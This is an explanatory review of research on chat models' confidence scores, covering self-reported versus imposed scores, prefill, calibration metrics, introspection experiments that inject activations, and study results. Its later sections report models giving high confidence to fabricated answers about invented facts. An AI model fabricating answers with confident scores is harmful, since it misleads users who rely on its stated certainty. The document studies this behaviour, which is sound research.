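# Self-reported and imposed confidence scores in calibration experiments on chat models

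## What is the difference between a self-reported and an imposed confidence score?

A confidence score is a number or phrase that expresses how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers who study the calibration of chat models collect a score for each of many answers, then check how often the answers at each level of confidence are correct. A self-reported score is one the model generates about its own answer, while an imposed score is one the experimenter types before the model has produced anything. For example, a researcher can ask a model "What is the capital of Belarus?", get "Minsk", then ask how sure it is and get a self-reported score of "80%". The researcher can instead type the question followed by "I'm 80% sure it's" and let the model complete the sentence, again with "Minsk". Here the 80% is imposed, and the researcher could have typed the same number after a question about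 any other country.

### Text the model did not write

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Models trained for conversation work the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, describes all such models, chat-trained or not, as continuing a sequence of tokens.

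A chat model receives a conversation as one long stretch of text. A chat template, the format that the model expects, divides this text into turns. Typically, one marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a third opens the assistant's turn. As Hugging Face explains, the software can add that last marker to signal that a reply comes next. The markers don't verify who wrote each turn, so an experimenter can write half a sentence into the assistant's turn and the model will continue from there. This is called prefill, and Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* offers it to customers as a way to steer the format of a reply. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, pointed out that language models typically have no explicit way to distinguish tokens they sampled from tokens a third party supplied.

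Anthropic does not support prefill in extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it replies. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software vendor Agno, states that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefill at all. With those models, an experimenter has to put the score in the user's turn or in an earlier assistant turn that is followed by a user message.

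### Self-reports and the measures researchers set beside them

Self-reports come in several forms. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared a one-stage prompt, in which the model gives its answer and a probability in the same reply, with a two-stage prompt, in which it answers first and rates the answer in a second round. They also let models choose from a list of phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". Researchers have to assign each phrase a number before they can compute with it, so the model doesn't set the score entirely by itself. In one version, Tian and colleagues took the numbers from a survey of 123 respondents. In another, they used the accuracy they had measured for each phrase on a separate set of questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*,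 used seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and spaced them evenly between 0 and 1.

The other common measures never ask the model to write down a confidence value.

A token score is calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take their geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. These probabilities depend on the text before the answer, so a token score is defined only for a given prompt. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the same answers had a mean token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them.

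P(True) comes from Kadavath and colleagues. The prompt contains the question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The researchers then read off the probability the model gives to "(A)". In a variant, the prompt also lists five answers the model had sampled for the same question, which improved the ratings on short-answer tasks.

Resampling agreement requires asking the same question repeatedly. Tian and colleagues drew ten answers, used a language model to decide which of them meant the same thing, and took the most common answer, with its share of the ten as the confidence score. If eight of the ten answers are "Minsk", the score is 0.8. The measure is coarse when samples are few. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used three extra samples in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, so the share that agreed with the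 original answer could take only four values.

### Where a score can come from

The Belarus example shows two sources of a confidence score. Calibration experiments also use others, and in some of them the experimenter and the model each contribute part of the score.

| Origin of the score | Who chose the number | Can it carry information about this particular question? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own report after answering | The model, on a scale the experimenter set | Yes, provided the reports vary from question to question |
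| A phrase planted before the answer | The experimenter | Not if every question gets the same phrase |
| A number planted after the answer | The experimenter | Only if the experimenter took it from something about the question |
| Example scores in the prompt, or training labels | The experimenter or a labelling procedure chose the examples; the model generates the final score | The examples carry none; the final score can |
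| A change to internal activations | The experimenter chose the push; the model generates the number | A uniform push carries none; the differences that survive it can |
| Another estimator (token score, P(True), resampling agreement) | A calculation on the model's probabilities or samples | Yes |

A self-reported score can be uninformative. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters given a minimal prompt reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers were correct. A model that writes "95%" after every answer is still self-reporting, but its scores do not distinguish one question from another.

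*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) is the standard experiment on phrases inserted before the answer. It placed fifty expressions such as "I think it's" between trivia questions and answers, and then seven numerical templates at levels from 0% to 100%. Because the phrase comes before the answer, it is one of the conditions under which the model answers rather than an assessment of the answer. Accuracy did change with the wording.

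A score that the experimenter inserts after the answer can only influence what comes later, such as a second rating or a decision to withdraw the answer. Imposed scores can still be informative, depending on how the experimenter chose them. If the experimenter puts 80% after every answer, the score gives no information about any particular answer. If the experimenter inserts the score that the model gave the same item earlier, word for word (a replayed score), it is as informative as the original self-report. If the experimenter uses the answer key to put 100% after right answers and 0% after wrong ones, the score gives more information than the model had when it answered.

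An imposed score is also easy to confuse with a supplied answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options of a multiple-choice question in either the assistant's or the user's turn, and asked the model how confident it was in that option. The experimenters supplied the answer, but the model generated the rating, so the score is self-reported.

Example scores and training labels are harder to classify as self-reported or imposed. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds, over 30 models, that prompt design mostly changes the distribution of the reported numbers. Training changes the model itself. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and, if 20 were right, added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. From these, the model learned to output a probability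 of knowing the answer to new questions. They read this probability from an extra output attached to the model, after early trials of a version that wrote the percentage in words showed no major gains. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes training the written score, using labels based on how much the model's resampled answers agree. In these set-ups, researchers choose what the model learns to imitate but not the number it gives for a new question.

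Finally, an experimenter can intervene on the model's activations, the values it computes between input and output, instead of on the text. Adding a chosen direction to the activations is called steering. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, steered Google's Gemma 4 along a direction associated with stated confidence and checked whether the model later kept its answer or abstained. If the steering is the same on every question, it carries no information about any particular question, but the score the model writes while steered may still vary from question to question.

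### Measuring a score against the answers

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of right answers. If a score is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers scored 80% are right. Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. A score can have one without the other, so researchers usually report several metrics. Suppose a model gives ten answers. It scores five of them 0.9, and four of those are right. It scores the other five 0.6, and two of those are right.

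**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Accuracy is 4/5 = 0.8 in the 0.9 bin and 2/5 = 0.4 in the 0.6 bin, so it differs from the confidence score by 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, where 0 would be perfect calibration.

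The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. The four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 0.85. The two right answers at 0.6 contribute 0.4² = 0.16 each and the three wrong ones contribute 0.6² = 0.36 each, for a total of 1.40. The Brier score for all ten answers is (0.85 + 1.40) / 10 = 0.225.

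**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as one half. With six right answers and four wrong ones, there are 24 pairs.

- In 12 pairs the right answer scores higher (four right at 0.9, three wrong at 0.6). These count 12.
- In 10 pairs the scores tie (four pairs at 0.9 and six at 0.6). These count 5.
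- In 2 pairs the right answer scores lower (two right at 0.6, one wrong at 0.9). These count 0.

AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose the experimenter now discards the model's scores and writes 0.6 after every answer. Six of the ten answers are right, so ECE falls to 0. The Brier score rises slightly, to 0.24, and AUROC drops to 0.5, because identical scores cannot rank the answers. Tian and colleagues make the same point about a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50%. An experimenter who knows the overall accuracy can therefore get a lower ECE than the model's self-report by using a number that contains no information about any single question. Shuffling the ten scores among the answers also breaks the link between each score and its answer, while keeping the same values.

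ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable either. Kim and Kang, like Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, use ten equal-width bins, as in the example. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, which would put one answer from this small sample in each bin and give an ECE of 0.39. Tian and colleagues describe a squared version, which would give 0.025. ECE also treats every score as a probability of being correct, but Kim and Kang note that a token score need not be one. AUROC avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

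### Three things a score might track

All these metrics compare the score with correctness, which depends on facts about the world, such as whether Minsk is the capital. A score might instead track the model's internal certainty, meaning how strongly its computation favours this answer over the alternatives. Nobody can observe that certainty directly. Token scores, P(True), resampling agreement and activation readings all approximate it, and they can give different results.

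A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer is certain but incorrect. Meyer and colleagues asked two models 100 trivia questions and found that all the extra samples agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. A reported confidence of 95% on those items would have been a poor guide to whether the answer was correct, but quite possibly an accurate description of the model's own state. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) similarly found that a model's activations just before the answer predicted a substantial part of both its stated and token-based confidence, but separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. Kumaran argues that stated confidence mostly reflects readiness to commit to an answer, which is close to certainty but perhaps not the same.

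The last possibility is that a self-reported score reflects what a listener expects to hear. People use the language of confidence for many purposes besides reporting a probability, and models learn from what people write. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and found that "I'm sure" and "It must be" occur 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" occur 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People who know the answer tend to hedge, partly out of politeness. Percentages in web text also cluster at round values, with peaks at 50, 95 and 100. A model could produce a plausible "95%" by imitating these habits, without referring to its own state. Models also express confidence or doubt far more often when asked. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found such expressions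 in only 5% of models' answers by default, but in 65% when the prompt explicitly asked for one.

The right comparison depends on what the scores are meant to measure. To find out whether a self-reported score reflects the model's certainty better than an imposed one does, an experimenter has to compare both with some measure of that certainty. Accuracy alone is not enough, because scores copied from the answer key would get a perfect ECE, Brier score and AUROC without showing how sure the model was of its answers.

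## What would make a confidence score a genuine assessment?

An "80%" after the answer "Minsk" looks the same whether it reflects the model's certainty or only imitates how people write about confidence. Research on confidence and introspection (the capacity to observe one's own internal states) suggests five criteria for telling the two apart. Each criterion needs its own test, because a score can meet any four and still fail the fifth.

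| Criterion | Test | A score that fails only this criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare the scores with the right answers, or with a measure of the model's certainty | The score comes from the model's certainty and guides its choices, but is always 30 points too high |
| Causal dependence on an internal state behind this answer | Change the state and see whether the score moves | During training, the model memorised how often each of its answers is right, and it recites that figure |
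| Privileged access | Give an outsider the same visible text and see whether it does as well | The model writes out its doubts at length, then bases the score on what it wrote, as any reader could |
| Sensitivity to the answer's content | Keep the question, swap the answer, and see whether the score changes | The score reflects how easily something came up for this question, so "Minsk" and "Vilnius" get the same number |
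| Use in later decisions | Let the model withdraw answers and see whether it withdraws the low-scored ones | An extra output attached to the model gives good scores, but the model's later choices ignore them |

The causal criterion separates self-reported from imposed scores most directly. If an experimenter types 80% after the answer, no state of the model produced the number, even if it is accurate. An imposed score can still pass the test of later use, because the model may act on it. A replayed score is in between, because a state of the model once produced it, but changing the model's current state would not alter it.

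A confidence score can be useful without being sensitive to the particular answer, so that sensitivity is easy to overlook. A model may be able to estimate the probability that it knows the capital of Belarus before choosing a city, and Kadavath and colleagues trained models to output such estimates. This estimate helps a user decide whether to ask the model, but it cannot show that Minsk is a better answer than Vilnius. Researchers can test for sensitivity to the answer by supplying several answers to the same question, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did with multiple-choice options.

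A model can use a confidence score in later decisions even if the score is not accurate. Kumaran had four models answer a question and state their confidence, then decide whether to give the user the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that decision substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

### Why accuracy is not enough

The wording of a question often shows how hard it is. Most people can tell that naming the year Augustus De Morgan published an article called "Trochoidal Curve" is harder than naming the capital of France. A model could base its confidence scores on how hard each question looks, without using anything about its own answers, and the scores would still rank right answers above wrong ones fairly well.

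In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on records of which questions eight different models had answered correctly. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, it predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were right better than Llama3-70B's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher. The predictor's input included the question, the response and the name of the model that wrote it, but nothing of that model's internal state. If accuracy were the only criterion, this external score would be a better self-assessment than Llama3-70B's own.

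Signals taken from inside a model can have the same weakness. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), classifiers trained on a model's activations could predict success at factual recall from fairly early layers, but a baseline that used only the prompt did nearly as well.

Two scores can also be equally accurate but barely correlated. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) used five methods to have models rate the individual tokens of their translations, and compared the ratings with internal signals such as token probabilities. The ratings and the internal signals did about equally well at detecting errors and at calibration, although results varied by model. The correlation between them was close to zero. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy could have concluded that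 the models based their ratings on their token probabilities.

### Three accounts of introspection

In philosophy, privileged access is a way of knowing your own mental states that no one else can use to know them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it. Philosophers disagree about how much human self-knowledge works like this, and researchers disagree about whether a language model's report must do so to be a genuine assessment.

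Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's description of its own internal state:

- Accuracy: the description "must be accurate". A model that claims knowledge it does not have fails this.
- Grounding: the description "must causally depend on the aspect that is being described", so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model only because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture.
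- Internality: the influence of the state on the description "should not route through the model's sampled outputs". A model that notices it has been jailbroken by rereading its own strange replies does not qualify.
- Metacognitive representation: the description must "derive from an internal metacognitive representation of the state itself". Suppose a researcher stimulates neurons that push a model towards the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may start with "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and complete the sentence with "love" because of the push, without having registered anything about its own state beforehand.

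Lindsey tested for grounding by taking the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adding it to a model's activations. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was injected at the best layer and strength. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes this as demonstrating privileged access. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and says the experiments give only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

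Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, set a less demanding standard. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. When Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, it claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times". The model could not have done this, and they attribute the description to mimicry of human writers. Gemini also estimated its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. The model has no direct access to this setting, but it can read the text, which the setting affects. Comșa and Shanahan accept a correct estimate as a minimal example of introspection.

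In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reject that example. They compare it to a person who wakes up, is shown a thermometer reading taken during sleep, and correctly reports a fever. The person's temperature caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They say introspection requires a process that gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

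They also repeated the temperature test on four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Models judging each other's sentences did no worse than the model that had written them, but accuracy was no better than chance in either case. The comparison therefore shows that these models could not report their temperature, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model that could would have an advantage over an outsider.

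These accounts differ in how they treat a model that writes "80%" after "Minsk" when its internal certainty is about 80%. For Comșa and Shanahan, the report is introspective if that certainty caused the number by any route, even if the model wrote several sentences weighing Minsk against Vilnius and chose 80% after rereading them. Lindsey's internality condition excludes that case because the certainty affected the number through text the model had already written. Without such text, Lindsey would still require the model to have represented the fact that it was fairly sure, rather than the strength of its preference for Minsk influencing the number directly.

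Song and colleagues would not count a model's report of "80%" confidence as introspective if an outsider could estimate the model's certainty equally well from the question and answer, using no more computation than the model did. The report would still count if the outsider could match it only by sampling the model ten times, because that takes more computation.

None of the three accounts requires Minsk to be the right answer, since the report is about the model, not Belarus. They also don't require the model to act on the report. Comșa and Shanahan discuss a definition by Kammerer and Frankish that comes closer to requiring this, under which a system must represent its own states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour.

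### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested privileged access by comparing how well two models predicted the same behaviour. They fine-tuned one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, phrased as hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be. They fine-tuned another model on the same examples and tested both on new tasks. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. A difference in general ability cannot explain these results, because each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

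In a part of the study closer to confidence, Binder and colleagues trained the models only on their most likely behaviour, not on how likely it was. They compared the models' predictions with the distribution of their actual replies, estimated from 20 samples per prompt. On a task about animal names, Llama's average deviation fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training, compared with 21.3 with training on another model's behaviour. Llama had apparently learned something about the spread of its own answers that was not in the training examples. The improvement was smaller for the other properties they tested on Llama.

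The advantage also disappeared on a task that resembles a confidence judgement. Binder and colleagues trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions were correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o's 76.5%.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two objections to studies of this kind. First, the models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection, so the results may not apply to models as people normally use them. Second, a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two differ in training data and built-in tendencies. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its reply internally and then works out a property of it. If so, its advantage comes from rerunning its own computation, and it need not be observing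 a state it is already in. The 2025 study tested 21 open models in areas including grammatical knowledge, where researchers can directly measure what a model knows, and did not find introspection.

More recent evidence on explanations supports privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helps predict its behaviour elsewhere. It replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better for predicting behaviour in every model family, even when the replacement came from a stronger model.

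Predicting correctness is a different task, because it depends on facts outside the model. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer MMLU questions correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the predictors could also see the response, Qwen did better than Llama at predicting both models' correctness, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the answers. They conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. The question-only figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, and always predicting a correct answer would have scored about the same.

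*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why a self-advantage might not show up, which is that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Pairs of the three models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. An outside model can therefore predict another model's success from its own.

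To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues trained classifiers on each model's activations while it read a question, then looked at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Across all questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness about as well as another model's did. On the questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual knowledge, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but no advantage in mathematics. One plausible reason is that models differ in which facts they have stored, while a hard mathematical problem is hard for all of them.

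The factual result makes privileged access possible for questions like the capital of Belarus. It does not show that self-reported scores use that access, because Ashuach and colleagues read the activations directly and never asked the models for a score. More broadly, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) describes privileged access as a matter of debate and states that its results neither support nor deny it for models without fine-tuning.

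### Reconstructing confidence from the reasoning text

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, which gives an outsider much more to read. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) studied a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 270 questions. They made the model reason for a set number of tokens, adding the word "Wait" whenever it stopped early, and then had it give an answer and a percentage confidence. With no reasoning, the percentage barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80.

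Podolak and Verma then gave DeepSeek's reasoning, without the final answer or score, to GPT-4o-mini. This reader model listed the candidate answers mentioned in the text and predicted which one DeepSeek would choose. The researchers used the spread of its probabilities over the candidates as a measure of uncertainty. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the reader's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own percentage. They conclude that the model has no hidden estimate of its certainty to report, and that the percentage summarises the alternatives that came up in the reasoning.

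The results support a weaker conclusion. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, where 1 would mean identical ordering of the questions. The reader was about as good as DeepSeek at spotting errors, but it often gave low scores to different answers. The prompt had also told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and the sample reasoning in Podolak and Verma includes the words "My confidence is high". The reader may therefore have been picking up a self-report that DeepSeek had already written. Even with no reasoning, DeepSeek's percentage had an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions, so some information about correctness was available before the model wrote any reasoning.

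The experiment shows that an accurate score after long reasoning is poor evidence of privileged access. Such a score could still be introspective under Comșa and Shanahan's account. It would not be under Lindsey's account if the model had relied on its written reasoning, or under Song and colleagues' account if a reader could give an equally accurate score with no more computation.

### Testing reports against a known change

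Nobody can observe a model's certainty, so a report about it is harder to check than a report about a change the experimenter has made. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered activations in some trials while the models processed a benchmark question, and left the activations unchanged in matched sham trials. The models then had to report whether their computation had changed and how sure they were.

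None of the eight open-weight models, which had between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, could distinguish altered trials from sham trials in its yes-or-no reports. In the largest set of trials, 11,216 matched pairs from two of the models, the AUROC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The models' activations did contain the information, because a simple classifier trained on them identified altered trials with 95.8% accuracy in one of these two models and 75.0% in the other. When Ferrara fine-tuned one model to report such changes, it classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials correctly.

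Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed in every trial with a usable report, but its mean confidence in that answer was 0.858 in sham trials and 0.620 in trials where Ferrara had altered its activations. Its confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. GLM-4-9B's AUROC was 0.571, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was 0.503. These were the strongest results among the eight models, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting them. Ferrara therefore treats the Qwen result as established and the GLM result as only suggestive.

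Qwen's score depended causally on an internal state. The questions were the same in both kinds of trial, so the wording cannot explain the drop in confidence. But the change to the activations may have lowered the number directly, just as stimulating neurons could make a model say "love". Ferrara calls this first-order leakage, and distinguishes it from second-order access, in which one part of the computation reads or summarises the state of another. The experiment does not show which of the two lowered Qwen's confidence. Qwen was also rating an answer about its own processing, and a model might produce a confidence score for an answer like "Minsk" in a different way.

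### Imitation and internal signals

Sceptics argue that a model writes "80%" because people do, and that it can imitate them without drawing on its own certainty. Lindsey accepts that models can learn from training data how to act like introspective agents, whether or not they are. Gemini's account of reading its poem aloud is an obvious example, because it describes something that people do and the model cannot. Imitation would also explain the temperature reports that followed the style of a sentence instead of the actual setting.

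However, imitation does not rule out sensitivity to an internal signal. People learn the word "hungry" from others, but their own state still determines when they use it. Comșa and Shanahan make the same point about language models, arguing that the ability to simulate introspection does not rule out real introspection. Binder and colleagues suggest how a model could combine the two when it reports confidence. If it gives an answer a probability of 80%, it could convert this into the phrase "I'm 80% confident", which it has learned from human text. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

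If both human habit and the model's own state influence a confidence score, they may affect different properties of it. Suppose a model only writes 80%, 90% or 95%, because people like to use those numbers, but writes 80% when its preference for an answer is weak and 95% when it is strong. If half of its answers are wrong, its calibration will be poor. Its discrimination could still be good, because the order of the scores would come from the model's own state even though the numbers came from human habit.

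## How well do self-reported scores track correctness and other measures of certainty?

Early evidence on chat models favoured self-reported scores. In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on factual questions and found that the probabilities the models wrote down were usually better calibrated than their conditional probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). Conditional probabilities were not available for many chat models, so the researchers approximated them by sampling repeatedly and measuring how often the answers agreed.

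The size of the improvement depended on the dataset and the prompt. The table shows ECE on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. For the last column, the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the one it rated most probable.

| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, written | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, written, one guess | SciQ, written, four guesses |
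|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

With a single guess, the written probability at least halved the calibration error compared with sampling for three of the five models on TriviaQA. On SciQ it was worse than sampling for both Claude models, and the error fell sharply only when the models listed alternatives. The written scores were also not clearly better at ranking answers. When Tian and colleagues measured how accuracy rises as the least confident answers are dropped, the written score beat sampling for only two of the five models on TriviaQA.

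Sampling may have been a weak baseline because chat models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. This encourages a model to put most of its probability on the preferred answer instead of spreading it according to how likely each answer is to be right. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's token probabilities.

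### Agreement with the model's own probabilities

In August 2026, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* compared reported confidence with internal probabilities in 30 open models. On eight classification tasks, each model chose from a fixed set of answers and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The internal measure was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, relative to the other allowed answers.

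Across individual questions, the average correlation between reported confidence and internal probability was 0.135, so one score accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Averaging both scores over each setting (a combination of model, task and prompt) raised the correlation to 0.48. Settings with higher internal probabilities therefore tended to have higher reported confidence, but within a setting, reported confidence gave little indication of which answers had higher internal probabilities.

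Instruction-tuned models often reported higher confidence than the base models they came from, and their reports were less well calibrated (mean ECE of 0.287, against 0.191 for base models). Their item-level correlation was slightly higher (0.172 against 0.118), but this difference could be due to chance. Training may not be the only cause of these differences, because the base models saw two worked examples of the answer format while the instruction-tuned models received written instructions.

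The study attributes much of the weak correlation to a lack of variation. If a model gives a probability near 1 to almost every answer and writes 9 after almost every answer, there is little variation to correlate. The study describes reported confidence as a lossy channel, in which many different internal states produce the same number. The scores still carry some information. With 16 answers per question sampled from GPT-4.1 nano, a majority vote was 73.1% accurate, and weighting each vote by its reported confidence raised accuracy to 78.3%.

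### Why results range from near-perfect to inverted

Some recent results look far better. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for an answer and a confidence score in the same reply, and the scores separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. These figures come from only 99 TriviaQA questions (one of the original 100 was excluded), and the models made few mistakes. DeepSeek made nine, so moving a single wrong answer from the lowest score to the highest would lower its AUROC by 0.11.

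Automatic grading marked four correct DeepSeek answers and three correct Sonnet answers as wrong. In one case, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. When a correct answer with a high confidence score is marked wrong, it looks like overconfidence, so a few such grading errors can make a model seem much worse calibrated than it is.

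At the other extreme, Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report that confidence was highest when models were making things up. They tested models from four open families (OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral) and found AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36. An AUROC below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to get higher confidence scores than right ones. The questions covered common facts, odd but true facts (wombat droppings are cube-shaped), things nobody could know, and plausible inventions such as a syndrome with a made-up name. Confidence was moderate on the facts, lower on the unknowable questions and highest on the inventions.

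Mason and Anand think training for fluent text causes this result, since an invented answer can read more smoothly than an obscure fact. Their choice of questions probably also matters. A model that accepts a false premise will get every question built on it wrong, and the wording doesn't indicate that the premise is false. The result shows that confidence can be a very poor guide to correctness across these kinds of question, but not that wrong answers to ordinary trivia questions get higher scores than right ones.

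They also prove, under stated assumptions, that a model that sees only the question cannot always be honest. If it cannot tell whether "Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study" exists, it cannot both answer when the study is real and abstain when it is not. The proof covers only the choice between answering and abstaining, so the same model could still write "50%", which might describe its uncertainty accurately.

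In a smaller experiment, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on identifying an author's age. On one item, the writing style pointed to the wrong person, and the models it misled most severely reported 73–88% confidence. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers.

The mix of questions can change the AUROC even if the scores are equally good. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated questions whose chance of a correct answer was spread evenly from 0% to 100%. They gave each answer a score equal to its question's chance, whatever the answer was. These scores had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. If the chances had run only from 40% to 60%, the scores would have been just as well calibrated, but their AUROC would have been about 0.57. A high AUROC on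 trivia questions may therefore partly reflect a wide range of difficulty.

Accuracy has a similar effect on ECE. A model that always writes 90% is 10 points too confident when it gets 80% of answers right, and 65 points too confident when it gets 25% right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports a similar pattern in five small open models. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the models were right 16–29% of the time, and their reported confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60–78 points. On easier tests, the self-reported scores were sometimes better calibrated than token scores and sometimes worse.

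The three studies contradict each other less than they appear to, because they tested different things. Meyer and colleagues tested two recent models on questions they mostly got right, and compared confidence with correctness. The 30-model study tested many older and smaller models and compared confidence with internal probabilities. Mason and Anand used questions designed to trigger fabrication. None gives a general figure for how well models report their confidence.

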